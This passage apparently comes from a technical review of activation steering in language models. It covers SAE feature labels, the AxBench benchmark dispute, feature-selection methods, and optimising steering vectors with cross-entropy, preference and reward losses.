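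We can't tell from these two cases how often labels fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent change of voice. They attribute this to Qwen's text becoming repetitive at the strengths needed to change its style, so finding no other cases doesn't mean they are rare.

A label that passes a test at one steering strength has therefore been shown to hold only at that strength, and probably only for the prompts used in the test. Steering both positively and negatively can reveal more about a feature. For example, *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes features associated with narrative text that bring out the model's Assistant persona when steered negatively.

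Such tests also need a good way to recognise broken text. A standard detector for repeated words and very short answers found no problem with the Qwen answers at +500, although their vocabulary was less than half as varied as without steering. Scoring text by how predictable it is to the unsteered model can rank broken text above a real change of voice, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

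### Damage to unrelated tasks

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered with three features at once and compared the results with those from random directions that disturbed the activations by about the same amount. When they suppressed three Qwen features together, some recipes and tyre-changing instructions kept their layout but were filled with invented codes. A detector for this pattern flagged 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. Five other sets of three features produced no such answers in 360 attempts, so the pattern seems specific to the original three.

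The random directions still damaged Qwen's output. The repetition detector flagged 8.5% of answers under the random directions, against 4.2% under joint suppression, and vocabulary was only slightly more varied, at 65% of its normal variety against 56%. On Qwen, the feature directions clearly caused a different kind of damage from the random ones, but it isn't clear that they caused more.

The difference was larger in the other two models. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of answers on unrelated tasks, compared with 1.7% for random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features broke 20.8%, compared with 12.5% for a single feature at about the same distortion and none for random directions. The Llama result is especially useful because its SAE was trained on the same chat model, whereas the other two SAEs were trained on base models.

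However, these random directions were uniform, which made for a weak control in GPT-2, and covariance-matched directions might do more damage. The experiments show that a feature can harm performance on tasks its label doesn't cover, but they don't show that the concept it represents causes the harm.

### What a fixed vector cannot do

Optimisation can find a better vector to add, but a fixed vector still adds the same thing in every context. Just before the logits, and ignoring the final normalisation, this sets a strict limit. If we want the logits to change by $t_c$ in context $c$, and a fixed vector changes them by $w$ in every context, the smallest possible error is

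$$\min_w \mathbb{E}\,\|t_c - w\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|t_c\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,t_c\|^2$$

If all the desired changes have length 1 and there are many contexts, the best fixed vector misses about $1 - C$ of their squared length, where $C$ is the average cosine similarity from FEGA. That is about 20% for a feature that only just counts as having a single direction, and 95% for the copying feature with 20 different words. More training data or a better optimiser can't reduce this error.

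The limit is looser at earlier layers, because later layers can turn the same vector into different outputs. FEGA relies on this, since it removes the same direction every time but the logits change in different ways. A fixed vector could therefore start a copying operation, provided later layers can identify the word to copy.

The same *task vector* can produce different outputs for different prompts. Researchers extract such a vector from a prompt that contains worked examples, then add it while the model processes a prompt without them. However, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a single task vector can express only a restricted class of mappings. Accuracy was close to 50%, or chance, on tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse. When converting between upper and lower case, the model could choose the right letter for each prompt, but not the right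 case.

The alternative is to compute the vector from the context. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, fit a linear map that takes the final-layer activation for a prompt without worked examples and predicts how adding the examples would change it. On eight classification tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, this method reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for the best of four earlier methods and 82.7% with the examples in the prompt. The methods also differ in which layers they use and how they extract the vector, so context-dependence may not explain the whole gain.

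A simpler option is to keep the direction fixed and compute only the strength from the activation, as in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026). This can help when the best strength differs between prompts, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists as one possible reason steering fails on many of them. It doesn't help when prompts need different directions. *MetaSteer* (2026) lets both direction and strength vary, but requires training an adapter instead of a single vector.

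## The AxBench dispute: are the features poor, or badly chosen?

In *AxBench*, an early large comparison of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts. On average, a single SAE feature did worse than a simple difference of means. One possible explanation is that SAE dictionaries contain few directions that are good for steering, as we might expect because SAE training ignores the output. Another is that they contain plenty, but Wu and colleagues used the wrong ones because they chose features by labels that describe when a feature is active. Two groups have since argued for the second explanation, and both got much higher scores from existing SAEs.

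### How AxBench scores steering

The concepts in AxBench are SAE feature labels that Wu and colleagues took from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for the features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each. The model to be steered wrote another 72 answers without the concept. Every method that learns from examples could use both sets.

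Wu and colleagues then steered the model while it answered ten new instructions at 14 different strengths. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it fitted the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any rating is zero:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen collected two answers that show how this works. While steered with a feature for alcohol, a model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5. While steered with a feature for China, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for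 the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the score. They also tested how well each direction detects its concept in text, using AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it (0.5 is chance). The table shows averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

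| Method | What it uses | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Written instructions to include the concept | – | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuned low-rank edits to activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | All the model's weights | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights, fine-tuned | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A direction trained on detection and output | 0.938 | 0.543 |
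| Difference of means | Average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | The feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | The feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | A direction trained on detection | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | A direction trained on output | 0.912 | 0.026 |

An answer scores at least 1 unless it is rated zero for including the concept, fitting the instruction or being fluent. An average of 0.165 under SAE steering therefore means that at most about one in six answers met all three criteria, even minimally.

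Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For SAE-A, they chose the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples, whatever its label. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse, so more accurate descriptions of when features are active would probably not have been enough to fix SAE steering.

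### A direction trained on the output

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns one unit vector $w$ per concept and uses it for both detection and steering. For a training text with activation $h_j$ at position $j$, it computes a detection score at each position, then adds $w$ everywhere in proportion to $\bar{a}$, the average of the $k$ highest scores:

$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h_j), \qquad h_j' = h_j + \bar{a}\,w$$

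Gradient descent then adjusts $w$ to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x\big) + \lambda\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{top }k} a_j$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the example answer and $P$ is the steered model's probability for each token. The left-hand term is low if adding $w$ makes the model likely to write the example answer. The right-hand term pushes the detection scores towards zero at all but $k$ positions, so that $w$ responds to only a few tokens.

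The best evidence that training on the output helps comes from comparing ReFT-r1 with the linear probe. Both learn a single unit vector from the same examples, and they detect concepts about equally well. But ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 for steering and the probe scored 0.098. The main difference between them is that ReFT-r1's loss depends on what the model writes. ReFT-r1 also beat the difference of means at all four layers. The choice of steering strength doesn't explain its lead, because it had the highest concept rating at any given level of instruction-following.

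The supervised steering vector complicates this, because it was trained using only the left-hand term of the loss, yet came last. One possible reason is that training adds the vector at its learned length, whereas the test multiplies it by a steering factor and a maximum detection score. ReFT-r1 also scales its vector by detection scores during training, so its training is closer to the test. AxBench therefore shows that a loss on the output can lead to a much better direction, but not that every such loss will. Other possible losses include one that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones.

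ReFT-r1's lead over SAE features is harder to interpret than its lead over the probe. ReFT-r1 learned from 72 examples of the kind of answer the judge would later check for. The SAE had no such examples, and training had fixed its directions before anyone chose the concepts.

### Input features and output features

In May 2025, Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. They distinguish *input features*, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from *output features*, which have an intelligible effect on what the model writes next. To tell them apart, they multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, a technique known as the *logit lens*. Let $\ell$ be the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens, $T$, that are also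 in $\ell$:

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in\ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the *output score*, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while strongly amplifying the feature. They then find $\ell^*$, the highest-ranked token from $\ell$, and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right)p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{original}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A feature scores close to 1 if amplifying it makes the model almost certain to write one of the tokens in $\ell$. Unlike gradient attribution, the output score measures the effect of a large intervention directly.

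The "primary" and "hair" features described earlier are extreme cases. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and the "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. In the layers between, both scores were usually low. Few features scored high on both. Steering with those few often made the model write words that go with the expected token instead of the token itself. For example, a feature that most strongly promotes "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over.

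Dropping features with low output scores improved steering. In continuations of 20 tokens, the average number of tokens from $\ell$ rose from about 0.5–0.6 with no filter to 1.1–1.4 with only features that scored at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the filter and the measure of success both use $\ell$. AxBench is a better test, since its judge rates an answer against the concept's label. The scores for Gemma-2-9B were:

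| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured it, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.602 | 0.580 |

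Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the scores from Wu and colleagues. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, the strictest filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the difference arose because their unfiltered features already scored higher than those of Wu and colleagues.

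They suggest that it came from different instructions or from instability in their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their averaging method may also contribute. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each answer. Arad and colleagues describe averaging each rating over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower result and can give a much higher one. Suppose one answer gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each has a harmonic mean of zero, but their average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Comparing the filtered SAE features directly with ReFT-r1 or LoRA in this table is therefore risky.

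Filtering also changes which concepts are included in the average. In AxBench each concept belongs to one SAE feature, so dropping the feature drops the concept. If half the features scored 0.6 and the rest scored 0, a perfect filter would double the average from 0.3 to 0.6 without improving any feature. Someone who wanted to steer towards a dropped concept would be no better off, unless another feature in the dictionary could do it. The experiment does show that some features steer well towards their own labels, and that we can find many of them with a single run of the model per feature.

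Later work supports the distinction between inputs and outputs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes, then tests and revises each. They illustrate the difference with a feature that responds to mentions of cats but promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Among features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B for which the agent found reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. A label based only on what activates a feature will therefore often misdescribe the effect of steering with it. On AxBench, choosing features by the agent's descriptions gave better steering than choosing them with the output-score filter.

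### Features matched to forum tags

A year after the first reply, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with ones that people had written. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the feature was active. They then tested how well a simple rule, "the post has this tag if the share is above $\tau$", predicted each tag:

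$$F_1^c = \max_\tau\,\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen set the constant $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, a false positive then counts about ten times as much as a false negative. The score therefore favours features that are rarely active for long in posts without the tag, even if they miss some posts that have it.

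They considered only tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score above 0.001, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs. They steered Gemma-2-9B with each pair at 20 strengths while it answered 20 instructions. They used cross-validation, choosing each feature's strength on some instructions and measuring the feature's score on the others.

With tags from several of the forums, steering scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. On the concept rating alone, SAE features nearly matched prompting, so most of the remaining gap was in fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for practical use. They could not get the method to work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

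The comparison with LoRA is less impressive because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the forum tags. They took its score from AxBench, where the concepts were Neuronpedia labels. Prompting scored clearly higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia labels, probably because the tags are simpler and easier for the model to interpret. LoRA might also have scored higher with the tags for the same reason.

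The judge also rated some answers too low. One answer steered with a "cavalry" feature turned a chicken into a horse, and one steered with a "spain" feature contained a comment in Spanish, but the judge gave both a concept rating of 0. Jørgensen and Hansen's scores may therefore understate how often features did something close to their labels.

### Labels, filter or strength?

The new pipeline differs from AxBench in its labels, its choice of features, its output filter and how it sets the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tested some of these differences separately.

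Steering strength probably explains little of the improvement. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, and present individual strengths as a change. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore changed two other things: they chose the strength from more instructions, and they clamped features instead of adding their directions. They didn't test the effect of these changes. But they also steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as low as SAE features had in AxBench. If they tuned the strengths of those features in the same way, which seems likely, better tuning alone did not help much.

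The output filter helped only modestly. Without it, the pipeline selects features only by when they are active, and those features steered almost as well. Jørgensen and Hansen call this surprising, because a feature that correlates with a topic need not cause the model to write about it. This result doesn't contradict those of Arad and colleagues, whose filter raised scores by only 27% at layer 20 and 7% at layer 31 at the same threshold of 0.001. Their largest gain came at 0.1, a threshold that Jørgensen and Hansen didn't use.

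The remaining possible sources of the gain are the labels and the choice of features. To separate them, Jørgensen and Hansen graded the features their pipeline had selected against their original Neuronpedia labels. These features still steered better than random ones, even without the output filter, so some of the gain comes from better features and doesn't depend on using the forum tags as labels. The tags account for at least some of the rest, since prompting also improved with them.

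Choosing features by their activity worked here, which is puzzling because SAE-A did the same in AxBench and gained nothing. One difference is that SAE-A had to find a feature for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could ignore any tag without a good match. The kind of concept may matter too. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball tracks a topic that will probably influence the next sentence as well, whereas a feature that is active on the word "primary" tracks a word that the model has just read and is not especially likely to write again. If this is right, activity is a reasonable guide to choosing steering features for broad topics but a poor one for single tokens, which many Neuronpedia labels describe.

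### Does interpretability predict steering?

Both replies compare features within existing SAEs. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five types, with about 50 to 820 features active per token, on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B.

A judge model wrote a description of each feature from 15 passages, then predicted which of 14 new passages would activate the feature. An SAE's interpretability score is the average accuracy of these predictions over 100 features. Its steering score comes from the AxBench procedure.

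The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores were weakly related, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.298 (95% interval 0.159–0.419). Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of SAE pairs ranked in the same order by both scores minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs ($\tau$ = 0.54) and not clearly different from zero in those with 160 or more active features per token. For gated SAEs, the estimate was negative.

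This compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better. It also doesn't show that good steering requires a sparse SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen tried sparser and denser SAEs from Gemma Scope and found little difference.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to select features. They amplify a feature by a factor of 10 on a neutral prompt and measure the change in the model's confidence:

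$$\Delta C = -\log p_{steered}^{max} + \log p_{original}^{max}$$

where $p^{max}$ is the probability of the most likely next token. They then select features for which $\Delta C$ is far from zero in either direction. Average steering scores were:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

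The improvement over the output score is 13–41% in this table, although the abstract gives an average of 52.52%. Even the smaller figures are probably too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several selections for each SAE, some with only a handful of features, and kept whichever steered best. With so few features, the best of several selections will look good partly by chance.

Still, this rule worked without using the feature's label or the tokens the feature promotes. It only detects whether the feature noticeably influences the next token. Many features in an unfiltered sample probably have too little influence at ordinary strengths to steer towards anything, and removing them raises the average.

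Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability stops mattering, or even becomes harmful, among the features that steer best. Their evidence is a $\tau$ of −0.069 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from selecting features. But the same improvement is a larger percentage gain for an SAE that starts with a lower score. If more interpretable SAEs start with higher scores, as the first result suggests, their percentage gains will tend to be smaller even if they also end with higher scores. To support their conclusion, they would need to correlate interpretability with the steering score after selection.

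### Combining features

AxBench and both replies steered with one feature at a time. If an SAE has split a concept across several features, each may steer poorly while their sum steers well. Combining features doesn't require changing how SAEs are trained.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) starts from methods that rank features by a statistic of their activity and combine the top $k$. As $k$ rose from 100 to 1,500, the success rate of most methods levelled off or fell, which means many lower-ranked features must add nothing or do harm. The researchers also took a set of 100 features, kept the top 50, and replaced the rest with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original. We would expect a few to do so by luck, but the result fits the view that small differences in rank are a poor guide to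 usefulness.

Their method, NIFS, fills part of the set with neighbours of the top-ranked features, which are features with similar decoder directions, and weights each neighbour in proportion to its similarity. It does this because an SAE may split one concept into several features with similar effects but different activity, so that a statistic picks up some and misses others. The researchers tested NIFS with four selection statistics on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge. NIFS raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, with a median gain of about 1.2 percentage points and a largest gain of 4.5. The ranking therefore misses some useful directions, though recovering them helped only slightly on these tasks.

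The baselines in that experiment may matter more than the new method. In five of the six combinations of model and task, all four ways of combining SAE features beat the raw difference of means, even without neighbours. On Llama-2-7B, for example, the difference of means succeeded on 67.9% of detoxification prompts. Keeping only the SAE features whose average activity differed most between toxic and non-toxic text raised this to 80.8%. A single SAE feature did worse than the difference of means in AxBench, but a sum of many features can apparently do better, perhaps because leaving out the rest of the dictionary removes differences between the two sets of examples that are unrelated to the target.

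Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses features jointly instead of ranking them one by one. The method, DESSIRT, describes a collection of texts by how often each feature is active in it. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_A$ in the target texts and $p_B$ in the model's ordinary ones, the difference between them is

$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_A) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_B)$$

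where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this comes to about 0.28 bits, and it is zero if the probabilities are equal. DESSIRT then looks for a sum of decoder directions that would make the total difference over all features as small as possible. To predict what a sum would do, it passes the vector back through the SAE's encoder. Let $z$ be the list of amounts of each feature to add. The total is then approximately a constant plus

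$$t^\top z + \frac{1}{2}\,z^\top Q\,z$$

The vector $t$ describes how much each feature helps by itself, and the matrix $Q$ describes how features add to or interfere with one another. The algorithm adds features one at a time, each time picking the one that lowers this expression most given those already chosen. It rejects features that would move activity too far from that of general text.

Morise tested DESSIRT by steering a model to write one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. When DESSIRT was applied at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, a judge found the intended kind of question in 94.6% of cases on average. A method that ranks features by their difference in activity reached 88.4%, and prompting reached 82.0%.

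Most of the lead over prompting comes from questions about scope, where prompting succeeded only 25.5% of the time, and prompting was better for two of the other six kinds of question. The comparison also favours steering because Morise reports each steering method's best result over many strengths, chosen by score on the test topics, while prompting had no strength to tune.

DESSIRT never measures an effect on the output, so its lead over the ranking method, if it holds up, would come from making better use of activity data rather than from replacing them. In a second experiment, Morise used a simpler version to make Llama-3.1-8B respond more safely to prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Many of the features this version selected were about equally active in harmful and harmless answers, so a ranking by difference would have passed over them. Of the ten most influential, four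 were active on dangerous content or on phrases of agreement and refusal. The other six tended to respond to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". The simpler version gave the safest answers of the steering methods Morise compared, but Morise didn't steer with the six features separately, so they may have contributed little.

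## How a steering direction is optimised

Steering with an SAE means choosing or combining directions from a fixed dictionary. Optimisation starts from the desired output and can find a vector that points anywhere in the activation space. The basic procedure is:

1. Freeze all the model's weights.
2. Choose a layer, and create a vector $v$ with one entry for each number in the activation. Start it at zero or at small random values.
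3. Run the model on a training prompt with $\alpha v$ added to its activations at that layer, and compute a loss from the output.
4. Backpropagate the loss through the later layers, and use the gradient to update $v$ alone.
5. If $v$ is now longer than a chosen limit, shrink it back to that length.
6. Repeat with more prompts, and keep the version of $v$ that does best on held-out examples.

Some methods don't limit the length in step 5, and some train vectors at several layers at once. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), which steers speech-recognition models, starts with a zero vector in every layer and trains all the vectors for 500 steps. It tests them on validation recordings every 33 steps and keeps the best set. The vectors converged well before the end, probably because there are few numbers to learn.

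### The cross-entropy loss and its gradient

The usual loss is the cross-entropy on an example completion $y$ of a prompt $x$, as in the left-hand term of ReFT-r1's loss:

$$L(v) = -\sum_t \log P_v\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\big)$$

where $P_v$ is the steered model's probability for each token. Let $p_t$ be the list of probabilities for all tokens at step $t$, and let $e_t$ be a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the vector we add, gradient descent moves $v$ in the direction

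$$-\nabla_v L = \alpha \sum_t J_t^\top (e_t - p_t)$$

The difference $e_t - p_t$ shows which logits should rise or fall, and $J_t^\top$ converts this into a change in the activation. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Attribution uses the same kind of gradient, but only to score existing directions. Optimisation recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a nonlinear response that a single first-order estimate would miss.

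We can see what the gradient does in the earlier example where the output is $y = a + 5b$ and the variances of $a$ and $b$ are 100 and 1. Suppose the model writes the target token with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-y})$, and $\alpha = 1$. Then

$$-\nabla_v L = (1-p)\,(1, 5)$$

If $a$, $b$ and $v$ all start at zero, $p$ starts at 50%. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves $v$ to $(0.05, 0.25)$ and raises $p$ to 79%. Two more steps raise $p$ to 86% and then 90%. The vector always points along $(1, 5)$, the direction to which the output is most sensitive. On a batch of prompts, the variances of $a$ and $b$ affect the size of $1-p$, and so how far $v$ moves, but not its direction.

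The example also shows why a length limit is useful. Because $p$ never reaches 100%, a longer $v$ always gives a lower loss. In a real model, a vector that kept growing would eventually push activations far outside their normal range.

Most of the experiments below use versions of the Adam optimiser, which divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of that coordinate's gradient. In the example, Adam would move both coordinates equally, so $v$ would point along $(1, 1)$ and change the output by 4.2 per unit of length, compared with 5.1 along $(1, 5)$. The variances still don't affect $v$, but an optimised vector doesn't necessarily point in the direction to which the output is most sensitive.

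The difference of means also minimises a loss, as *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves. For activations $h_+$ with a concept and $h_-$ without it, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(h_+ - h_-) - v\|^2$$

Its derivative is zero when $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$. An "optimised direction" is therefore distinct because we measure its loss at the output.

### How far the vectors generalise

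Venhoff and colleagues take their optimisation procedure from Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan, who in 2025 studied how well *one-shot* vectors, each trained on a single example, generalise. With one example, the gradient moves the vector towards anything that makes the example's completion more likely, including changes that help only on that prompt. The prompt-specific parts of the gradient tend to cancel when there are many examples. We therefore expect a one-shot vector to generalise well only if the later layers respond to it similarly on other prompts.

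Larger models may need fewer examples. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 models towards a rhyme and found that one pair of examples could be enough for the most capable models, while weaker ones benefited from more. But this may not hold for a vector optimised on one completion, which can overfit more easily.

A large training set doesn't guarantee generalisation either. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) optimised a vector to make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B imitate a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. They trained a second vector to make the model count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. For both, they used labelled examples of the task, tried every layer, and added the vector only at the last token of the prompt.

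Each vector was compared with a fine-tuned copy of the model that had never seen the task. This copy had learned the skill indirectly, from unrelated text written by another copy that had trained on the task. The scores for the random network are $R^2$, the share of variance in the correct answers that the predictions explain.

| Test | Optimised vector | Indirectly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, whole-number inputs | 0.39 | 0.38 |
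| Random network, 0.5 added to each input | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Random network, inputs written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counting, answers from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, answers from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The vector for the random network did surprisingly well on inputs within the range of its training data. Without it, only 0.1% of the model's answers had the right format, and a linear regression on the four inputs reaches only 0.27. But both vectors did much worse outside their training range, and the letter-counting vector never gave a correct answer above 10. The cause may be the limited effect of a single vector at one token rather than a weakness of gradient descent, since fine-tuning could adjust far more numbers.

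### Training on preferences

The cross-entropy loss raises the probability of one answer without singling out any other to avoid. A preference loss compares two answers to the same instruction, here an ordinary answer $y$ and an answer $y^c$ that includes the target concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a loss of this kind called RePS. Its main term is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

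$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log P_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log P_v(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ stops longer answers from counting for more. The weight $\beta$ is larger when the unsteered model assigns $y^c$ a much lower probability than $y$, and is never below 1. A second term trains the same vector to remove the concept. It deletes the activation's component along $v$ wherever that component is positive, and favours vectors for which this deletion makes $y$ more likely relative to $y^c$.

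An earlier preference loss, BiPO, measures how much steering changes each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this keeps the model too close to its normal behaviour, because steered answers are supposed to be unusual, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

They trained a vector for each AxBench concept from 72 pairs of answers. The average scores, again out of 2, were:

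| Method | Gemma 2, four layers | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, BiPO | 0.192 | – | – |
| Vector, cross-entropy | 0.650 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.720 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

The Gemma 3 columns use fewer concepts, better training data and longer answers, so they aren't comparable with the Gemma 2 column. On Gemma 2, both the cross-entropy and RePS vectors beat ReFT-r1, which scored 0.543 in AxBench.

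The most important comparison may be with AxBench's supervised steering vector, which isn't in the table. It was also trained with a cross-entropy loss, but scored only 0.026. Wu, Yu and colleagues raised this to 0.650 by making two changes to training. They multiplied the vector by a strength drawn at random from a range similar to the one used in testing, instead of training at one strength, and they searched over 72 combinations of training settings. Without the random strengths, scores varied much more between combinations. This supports the earlier suggestion that the AxBench vector failed because its training strength didn't match the strengths in the test.

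By comparison, switching from cross-entropy to RePS raised the score by only 0.07 on Gemma 2, and by 0.01 and 0.04 on the two Gemma 3 models. Repeated runs with identical settings could differ by up to 0.05, so the gains on Gemma 3 could be noise. The two losses also produced vectors with high cosine similarity. BiPO's low score is hard to interpret because its training did not use the same range of steering strengths.

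Prompting remained the best way to add a concept, but optimised vectors worked better when users tried to override an instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave models rules against certain kinds of output, such as emojis, then asked them to break the rules. On Gemma-3-27B, subtracting a RePS vector scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for a rule placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it.

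### Training on rewards

Cross-entropy and preference losses both need example answers. With a reward, the model writes its own answers and a checker marks them. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors this way on mathematics problems. To increase the expected reward $R$, they followed the gradient

$$\nabla_v R = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar{r})\,\nabla_v \log P_v(y \mid x)\big]$$

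where $r$ is the reward for an answer $y$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over all the model's attempts at the same problem. This resembles the cross-entropy gradient, but the model's own attempts replace the example answer and each has a weight. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts. The correct attempts then get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. If every attempt fails, all the weights are zero, so the vector learns nothing from problems the model never solves.

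Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, random sampling | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| No training, always the likeliest token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector (Qwen layer 16, Llama layer 9) | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The three trained versions also used random sampling. One vector achieved nearly 90% of the gain from fine-tuning in both models, measured from the top row. But always choosing the most likely token, without any training, achieved 36% of that gain in Qwen and 67% in Llama. Much of the improvement in Llama may therefore come from making the output less random.

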